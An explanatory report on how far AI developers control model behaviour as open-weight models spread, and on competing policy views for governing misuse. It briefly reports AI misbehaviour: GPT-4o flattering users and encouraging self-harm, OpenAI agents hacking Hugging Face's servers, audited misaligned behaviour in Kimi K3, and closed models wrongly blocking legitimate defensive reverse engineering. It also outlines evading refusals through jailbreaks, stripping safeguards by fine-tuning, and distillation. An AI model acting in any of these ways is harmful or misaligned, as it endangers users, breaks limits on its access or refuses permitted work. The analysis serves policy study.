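# How far developers control AI behaviour as capable models spread, and what this means for governing misuse

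## Model weights, safeguards and what changes when a model is released

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers. The company that makes the model, called its developer, adjusts these numbers using text and other data until a computer running them can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and sets the terms on which other people may use it. Some of those people will want to do harm, such as committing fraud, breaking into a computer network or getting help with a biological weapon. How much the developer can do about such misuse depends first on whether it keeps the numbers on its own machines or lets others have them, because anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on without asking permission.

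### What training puts into the weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units, with a number, called a weight, for the strength of each connection between them. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights rather than written as rules, and the weights can be saved in a file. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. There are about 117 billion of them, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the file size as 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls.

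Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and gains broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove later. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers give it examples of good answers to imitate, and reward or penalise its own attempts. In post-training, OpenAI taught its gpt-oss models to reason at length, use tools such as a web browser, refuse requests for illicit advice, and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal.

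A model trained to refuse a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it. Developers can also intervene earlier by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI tried to do with hazardous biology, so that the model learns less of it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It can adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language that the original training covered poorly. It can also add or overwrite behaviours, so it matters who can do it. Distillation trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). It requires a great many of the teacher's answers but no access to its weights, so people can copy part of a closed model's ability by using the ordinary service. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in June 2026 that it had identified large-scale attempts to distil its models.

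### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Built-in safeguards are limits that the developer has trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so they are included when the weights are released. External safeguards are limits around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, usage monitoring and the power to close accounts. Whoever operates the service controls these, and they do not carry over when the weights are released. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction. Its paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends shipping filters with open weights to guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but acknowledges that users can trivially switch them off.

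Much of a product's protection against misuse can sit outside the model's weights, as two products that Anthropic launched together in June 2026 show. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, which involved no attempts at evasion, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anyone who obtained the weights of either product would have the model without the classifiers.

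### One harmful request by two routes

Suppose a person asks a closed service for a working program to exploit a flaw in a company's server. The request comes from an account, and developers try to block fraudulent accounts. A classifier then checks the request. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if the classifier flags the request, the system can add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from responding.

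If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. Whether it refuses can depend on what the developer knows about the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse requests on more topics when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days. It also summarises interactions, which can reveal accounts whose requests look harmless individually but harmful together. Anthropic may then warn, suspend or ban the user. For July to December 2025, it reported 52,000 appeals from banned users and 1,700 overturned decisions, so bans are routine and sometimes mistaken.

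None of these layers is reliable alone. In a brief initial testing window, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that would work across many requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim is to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This depends heavily on the log and the ban, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts has to make them where the developer can see them.

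When a user gives the same request to a downloaded copy, there is no account to ban, no filter unless the user installs one, and no record except on the user's own machine. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusal. The user can try to get past it as often as they like, unobserved, or remove it by fine-tuning, which is often cheap.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that has downloaded the weights and built a service on top. Such a company can restore all the missing safeguards. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Microsoft and NVIDIA have since told companies much the same in a joint paper, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises. Whoever runs the copy is then in charge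 of the controls, which works well enough for a bank deploying a customer assistant but not at all when the operator wants to do harm.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a single scale of release, from models that never leave the laboratory to models that anybody can rebuild, with several options in between. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. The table lists the five degrees of release that matter most for misuse and what the developer still controls at each.

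| Degree of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Type requests into the developer's own application | The account, the requests and the answers | The model, the filters and any user's access |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software, often on behalf of their own customers | The business customer and its traffic; the end user only if the customer passes on an identifier | The same, though a ban on the customer also cuts off its users |
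| Hosted fine-tuning | Train an altered version that stays on the developer's machines | The training data as well as later use | The same, plus the altered version itself |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Download counts, but generally not use | Future versions and official downloads, but no existing copy |
| Full release with data and code | All of that, and also study or repeat the training | The same as for downloadable weights | The same as for downloadable weights |

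Developers have less control over API use than the table suggests. In its guidance for business customers, Anthropic advises them to consider assigning an identifier to each of their users, but lets them decide whether to pass those identifiers on. If they don't, Anthropic can see which company's product a request came through but may be unable to tell which person made it. Developers that host fine-tuning can inspect the training data, but Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised harmful data among the field's unsolved problems.

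Even so, in every row above the fourth, the developer can cut off access. It loses that ability once the weights are available to download. Releasing the data and code as well reduces its control only slightly further, though it helps outsiders study the model and build on it. Some developers attach licence conditions to their weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models. A licence creates a legal duty but adds no technical control. A developer can also vet people before they download the weights, and it then knows who took the first copy but not where it went next.

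Some experimental methods fall between withholding a model's weights and releasing them outright. A developer might keep some layers of the model on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or publish the weights in encrypted form and retain the sole ability to prepare inputs for them. Casper and colleagues found existing encryption frameworks practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. The researchers treat all three methods as possible steps in a staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for trouble before releasing the weights.

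### Why a release cannot be taken back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August it released gpt-oss-120b, and users were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release if a comparable fault had turned up.

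A developer can withdraw a closed model overnight or change it for every customer at once. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. The product page for the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, also records a revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it, and those with the most reason to keep the faulty version are the least likely to switch.

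Bengio and colleagues call removing the file from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and AISI notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread while a safer replacement makes the old one obsolete. But a motivated person needs only one surviving copy, on a private disk or another site. Companies that favour open weights accept this. Thinking Machines Lab, which developed the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, concedes both the misuse risk and the irreversibility in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), and argues for staged release on that basis.

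The permanence is also part of what makes open weights attractive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among their benefits a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a narrow task and pay only for computing power. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. But the permanence protects criminals as well as legitimate users such as hospitals, because a developer who has a change of mind cannot alter or withdraw a local copy.

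Weights can also be stolen, so a developer's control over a closed model depends on its security. A thief who copied a closed model would have everything described above, and probably a more capable model than any available for download. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

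### Behaviour, possession and use

A developer's "control" of its model can mean control over how the model behaves, control over who has the capability, or knowledge of who used it. A developer can have one of these without the others. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos 5 and relaxed the limits on the model's behaviour for those users. When an API customer passes on no identifiers for its users, Anthropic can filter every request without knowing which person sent a harmful one. OpenAI set the default behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, but when it released the model it gave up control over who has it and the ability to see what they do with it.

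Possession is the hardest of these for a single developer to govern. Even if a developer secures its weights, filters every answer and logs every user, other people can obtain much the same capability once a rival publishes a comparable model or somebody distils the developer's own. In mid-2026 AISI put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack tasks. Once open-weight models catch up with a closed model, its developer's filters and bans still restrict its own customers, but they no longer prevent people from getting a comparable capability elsewhere.

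## Three views on where misuse should be controlled

Because no single developer can control who has a capability, people who work on misuse disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some want governments to act on developers before they release a model. Others would let developers release models openly and would act against people who misuse them. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread under almost any rules, and wants to use the time before that happens to protect the likely targets.

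*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare these positions. It divides the path from a new AI system to the damage it does into five steps, and somebody can intervene at each one. The paper illustrates the steps with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people.

| Step | What happens in the phishing case | What could reduce the damage |
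|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Offer it only through a controlled service and remove users who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Make staff contact details harder to find; threaten punishment |
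| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the company's files | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign state | Plant false documents among the real ones |

Supporters of pre-release control focus on development and diffusion. Supporters of open release focus mainly on use, and supporters of preparation focus on use and everything after it. Hardly anyone wants to rely on a single step, so they disagree about which measures can be relied on most.

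### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, turned this disagreement into a public quarrel. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions, and China threatened to retaliate. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Kratsios's remarks also raised fears of an American ban on open weights.

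On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft that urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

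### Acting on developers before release

The argument for pre-release control runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack that does enormous harm.
2. Enough people want to do such harm that somebody will try.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, watch how people use it or keep its safeguards in place.
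4. For the worst harms, punishing the attacker or repairing the damage afterwards is not enough.
5. Governments should therefore make developers test capable models before release, and should restrict access where the danger is great enough.

The fourth premise is important because society deals with many kinds of misuse after the fact. A developer can stop its image generator from producing pornographic deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people, but social media companies can also find and remove them, and the police can prosecute whoever made them. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, prefer these later measures where they work, because restricting what a model can do also restricts its legitimate users. They call this the misuse-use tradeoff. A language model that refuses to produce any text about violence, for example, cannot help someone analyse a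 war novel.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capability are most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially serious, other measures do little on their own, and access can be restricted without much effect on legitimate users. Help with a biological weapon meets the first two conditions far more clearly than help with a deepfake does. Whether it meets the third depends on how people access the model. A company running a hosted service can give a verified virologist answers that it withholds from an anonymous account, but a developer cannot make that distinction among people who download public weights.

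Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, borrow their case from nuclear policy. States can deter one another with threats, they argue, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments should limit what terrorists are able to do. They call this nonproliferation and would pursue it in three ways:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, and chips could report roughly where they are and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country.
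- Developers would protect their weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for protection against the most capable states, which they consider implausible.
- Companies would filter requests and verify the identity of customers who want access to sensitive capabilities, and governments would test whether the safeguards hold. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause major harm.

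They think publicly releasing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival state stealing it, because release would give terrorists access to it. They therefore suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model that is as capable as an expert virologist.

In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its models' weights, and the worst model might be one it never releases. Amodei's second concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists. Amodei accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, but sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses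 are unlikely to be terrorists.

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban. First, the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which would mainly address the fear of authoritarian power but would also slow the training of models outside American jurisdiction. Second, the United States should act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get much more out of their chips and stay within months of the American frontier. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks are dangers from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

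Amodei does not say what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. A developer can add stronger filters around a closed model and try again, but with an open-weight model it must either fix the model itself or keep the weights private. A testing rule could therefore stop individual open releases without banning open weights as a category. *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the July letter and a proposed federal law, argues that any serious law would have this effect, and that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks while letting everyone publish whatever they like as long as it is open.

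A recent example supports keeping some control over models after release. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the fact that Anthropic runs Claude as a closed system. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

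A developer outside the rules can weaken pre-release control by publishing what others withhold. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would mean bringing in the Chinese government. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. That is plausible for pathogens, which cross borders, but the argument is harder to extend to hacking tools, which governments use themselves.

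### Releasing openly and acting on misuse

The signatories of the July letter concede much of what Amodei says about irreversibility. They write that the original developer cannot control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, partly for economic reasons. With open weights, a startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier prices for routine tasks. The signatories also value the control that open weights give customers.

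The signatories also argue for open weights on security grounds. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models have dangers of their own, since hackers can breach them and outsiders may be unable to see when they go wrong. If a country relied on a few closed providers, a failure at any one of them could do widespread damage. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and build safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source software.

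Safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face's servers, the company's staff tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so, as CBS News reports, the company used open-weight models. The announcement of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, had prompted calls to restrict open weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that such a broad restriction could leave defenders less ready.

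Amodei agrees that open weights can widen access, help competition and give customers more control, but disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years.

If developers may publish freely, somebody else has to answer for misuse. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes that whoever has control should be responsible. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a free website-building system that anyone may copy and change. He argues that if someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent site, that person is responsible for the fraud, because the Drupal project had no control over the site. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its own code, because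 it does control that.

Buytaert applies the same reasoning to AI. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls what it tells people about a model's origin and whether it checks the files. A company that builds a product on a model decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. A model may generate a command to delete a database, but the command does nothing unless someone has given the software permission to run it. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

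Regulation would follow the same pattern. Buytaert once favoured something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software but now prefers an approach like the one used for cars. A regulator approves a drug for particular uses, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve one by one. The government sets safety standards for car manufacturers and tests drivers separately, and many American states let crash victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk driver.

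Buytaert would still allow a government to block a release if it had clear evidence of two things. The first is that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing models and tools do. The second is that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country or distribution channel. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

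In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) focuses on this displacement, arguing that when a government restricts open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, all of which are harder to oversee. Such restrictions hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For most of the others, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have an AI system of their own.

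Gomes cites two signs of displacement. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had forbidden. Both examples show people getting round controls, but those controls covered chips and workplace software. The examples are therefore at best indirect evidence of what would happen if developers stopped publishing dangerous weights, particularly if several countries agreed on it.

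The case for open release can be put like this:

1. Open-weight models bring large benefits, and a restriction on release would take them from everyone in order to stop a few.
2. Whether a model does harm depends largely on what people do with it after release.
3. Defenders need capable models that they can run and adapt themselves.
4. If one country restricts release, much of the risk moves to places with less oversight.
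5. Governments should therefore allow release by default, hold each person or company responsible for what it controls, and block a model only on strong evidence that doing so would prevent a catastrophe.

Gomes only partly supports this position. The paper calls for chips that can prove how people are using them, and for an international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. One of its proposed rules would allow the most capable models to run only as approved copies on such chips. A developer could hardly publish such a model in the ordinary sense, since nobody would be free to copy it.

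Buytaert's principle works best when the people involved have something to lose. A company that sells an AI product has a reason to set permissions and keep logs, because regulators can fine it and customers can sue. A criminal who runs a downloaded model is the product's developer, operator and user at once, and will leave the controls out. Against that person, the principle relies on detection and punishment, and Buytaert includes a test for blocking a release because these might come too late.

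### Expecting spread and preparing for it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the premises behind pre-release control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that people will attempt them and that society is unprepared. Toner disagrees that the answer is to keep dangerous models from spreading for as long as possible. The alternative argument runs:

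1. A dangerous kind of misuse requires a certain level of capability, which need not be the best available.
2. Once one developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.
3. To keep it from spreading, governments would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success.
4. For a limited time, though, few people have the capability and everyone else can see it coming.
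5. Governments and companies should therefore use that time to protect likely targets, and should treat restrictions on access as a way to gain more of it.

Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target is concerned with the most advanced systems at any given date, which it can find because they need huge data centres. A government with a fixed-capability target is concerned with everyone who can do a particular thing, such as help a novice engineer smallpox, and that group keeps growing. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon shrank every year. Inspectors who began by watching enrichment plants would eventually be watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

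An adaptation buffer is the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models closed for a time before anyone publishes an equivalent. Researchers can in effect make it start earlier by forecasting the capability. One way to forecast it is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people with a model perform attack-related tasks than people without it.

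Suppose a group of hospitals needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable computer systems. If open-weight models match a closed model's new hacking ability after the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated, hospitals that start work when the ability first appears will finish 11 to 14 months too late. A credible forecast a year ahead would roughly close the gap. So would delaying the open release by an extra year, but the delay would help very little if the hospitals didn't use it to replace their systems.

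The best measures to take in the meantime depend on the threat. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other essential services rework their security, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, the options include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Many of these measures do not involve AI and would also help against attackers who don't use it.

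Bernardi and colleagues base a similar conclusion on the growing number of developers. As more organisations become able to train a capable model, some will leave out safeguards and some countries will not require them. Controls on development and diffusion will then cover a shrinking share of the capable models available. Bernardi and colleagues want society to get better at dealing with whatever gets past these controls, without proposing to abandon them. Society could then allow more open release and more beneficial use at the same level of risk.

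Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the more extraordinary a government intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the usual democratic process.

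The American government came close to this in June 2026. Lawfare reports that the government, fearing cyberattacks, banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. These orders were precautionary and applied to the developers rather than to any attacker.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such measures to escalate. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equally firm bottleneck, so a government serious about containing a capability would soon need power over open releases, access to closed models and perhaps what researchers may publish. They also cite the US government's abandoned attempts to restrict encryption software. Encryption later became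 the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle. If a country relies on keeping models scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could undo the whole defence, and the damage would be greater if the country had neglected other defences. Investment in resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, helps whatever the source of the attack. When computer worms first spread across the internet, people responded with better operating systems, automated testing, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk this time.

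Some cybersecurity officials seem already to have moved towards this view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be confined to well-meaning users. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from attackers may also divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems.

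Supporters of preparation acknowledge its weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the US government does badly. A president can order a company to withhold a model much more easily than Congress can fund security upgrades at thousands of hospitals. Toner worries that AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In either case the buffer could be too short. Toner also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which society has no comparable experience of adapting to.

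Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than it first appears. She reads them as wanting to block the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but in the April 2025 version of their paper they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner herself supports limited delays. They differ on how long restriction can work, how intrusive it should be, and whether governments will use the time it gives them.

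### Commercial interests in the dispute

Many participants in the July dispute stood to gain from the policy they supported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign for the letter, and open-weight models create business for companies that sell chips to run them. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. CTech's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* describes the purchase as a bet that open models will sustain demand for Nvidia's chips while some of its largest customers design their own. Nvidia also has a stake in closed models, since it does business with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026).

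AI Central's *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the companies' motives, reports that more than 270 companies had signed the letter within two weeks. One was Palantir, which had announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies. Many startups rely on open models because they cannot afford to send every task to a frontier service. Companies such as OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights.

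Anthropic has the opposite incentive. It told investors in October 2026 that substantially all its revenue came from its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It has no advertising business to fall back on, and cheap open models are becoming more widely used. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to various models, open models processed 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

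David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, which Amodei denied. AI Central observes that chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money Anthropic has spent on training. A ban on Chinese open models would have protected Anthropic from competition more directly, but Amodei opposed one. Buytaert, who co-founded a company built around open-source software, is concerned that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow may entrench them, even if nobody intends this. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would reduce that problem for small developers but not for a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

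These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims against evidence from people with less at stake. A chip company may still be right about defenders, and a company that sells closed models may still be right about biological weapons.

### What all three accept, and where they part

All three groups accept that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that safeguards on closed models sometimes fail, and none wants to ban open-weight models as a class. They also agree about testing more than the July dispute suggests. The letter's signatories favour rigorous evaluation, Buytaert would make developers responsible for it, and Toner wants the results to serve as an early warning. They disagree about whether a government should require testing and when it may act on a bad result.

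Buytaert's conditions for blocking a release closely resemble Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability. Both depend on whether the harm would be very great and whether gentler measures would fail. The views differ mostly in where they place the burden of proof. Amodei would require a developer to submit to tests before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous, while Buytaert would let the developer publish unless the government has clear evidence that it should not. Buytaert's rule could mistakenly allow a release that nobody can undo, while Amodei's could keep a useful model from people who would have done no harm.

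Four factual questions bear on which approach deserves the most weight.

**Do a developer's limits last?** If a model's limits still held after other people copied and altered it, the developer could publish its weights and still prevent some misuse. Amodei's tests could then lead to a safer open release. If anyone with the weights can easily remove the limits, deciding whether to publish is the developer's last effective control over misuse.

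**How soon does a capability spread?** Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on restrictions lasting long enough to be worth imposing. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt they can, because they estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. A gap that short also makes preparation harder, since many defences take longer to build. The speed of spread depends on how cheaply others can train, distil or steal an equivalent model, and on how many of them can afford to run it.

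**Does a release add to the harm?** A newly published model adds little harm if attackers can already get the same help from another model or a search engine. It may even reduce harm if defenders use it better than attackers do. The letter's signatories expect defenders to benefit, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will benefit more. Both could be right about different threats. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer.

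Buytaert's scheme depends on finding the person who misused a model. So does the threat of punishment, which Bernardi and colleagues include among their ways to discourage harmful use. Yet the letter's signatories say that altered versions are difficult to trace. If investigators cannot find the attacker, courts and regulators may turn to the developer, the hosting site or the company that altered the model, because they can identify those parties.

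## What developers decide, and what altered copies keep

Two models of similar ability can respond to the same harmful request in opposite ways, because their developers trained them differently. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared it with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability but refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

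A developer's decisions matter a great deal at release. But training also produces behaviour nobody intended, and anyone who copies the weights gets that behaviour too. They can remove some of what the developer put in much more easily than the rest.

### Differences between developers' models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, with a less one-sided result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a criminal or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that had no openly malicious framing and involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It answered more questions on sensitive biology than the American models did, and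 in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

Z.ai seems to have taught the model to recognise requests that sound criminal, but not technical work that would help a criminal. This limit is weak because an attacker can leave out the motive. It may also explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals from a model that CAISI saw refuse fairly often.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers switched on. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from safeguards around the American models rather than from their weights. This is the right comparison for judging what help a criminal can get today, but it exaggerates the difference between how well Anthropic and Z.ai train their models.

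A small audit of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the service running it. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) found misaligned behaviour in 4% of tests on Moonshot's own filtered service and in 22 to 26% when another company hosted the official weights without a filter. The model also reasoned before answering in the first setting but not in the second, so the filter cannot be credited with the whole difference. Even Moonshot's limits on hacking appear to have been light. According to the news site Forkast, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American governments, found that the model helped with exploit development "without pushback".

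Developers also shape what a model says about politics. In a separate test of an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time when the testers wrote in Chinese and 7% when they wrote in English. A company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant.

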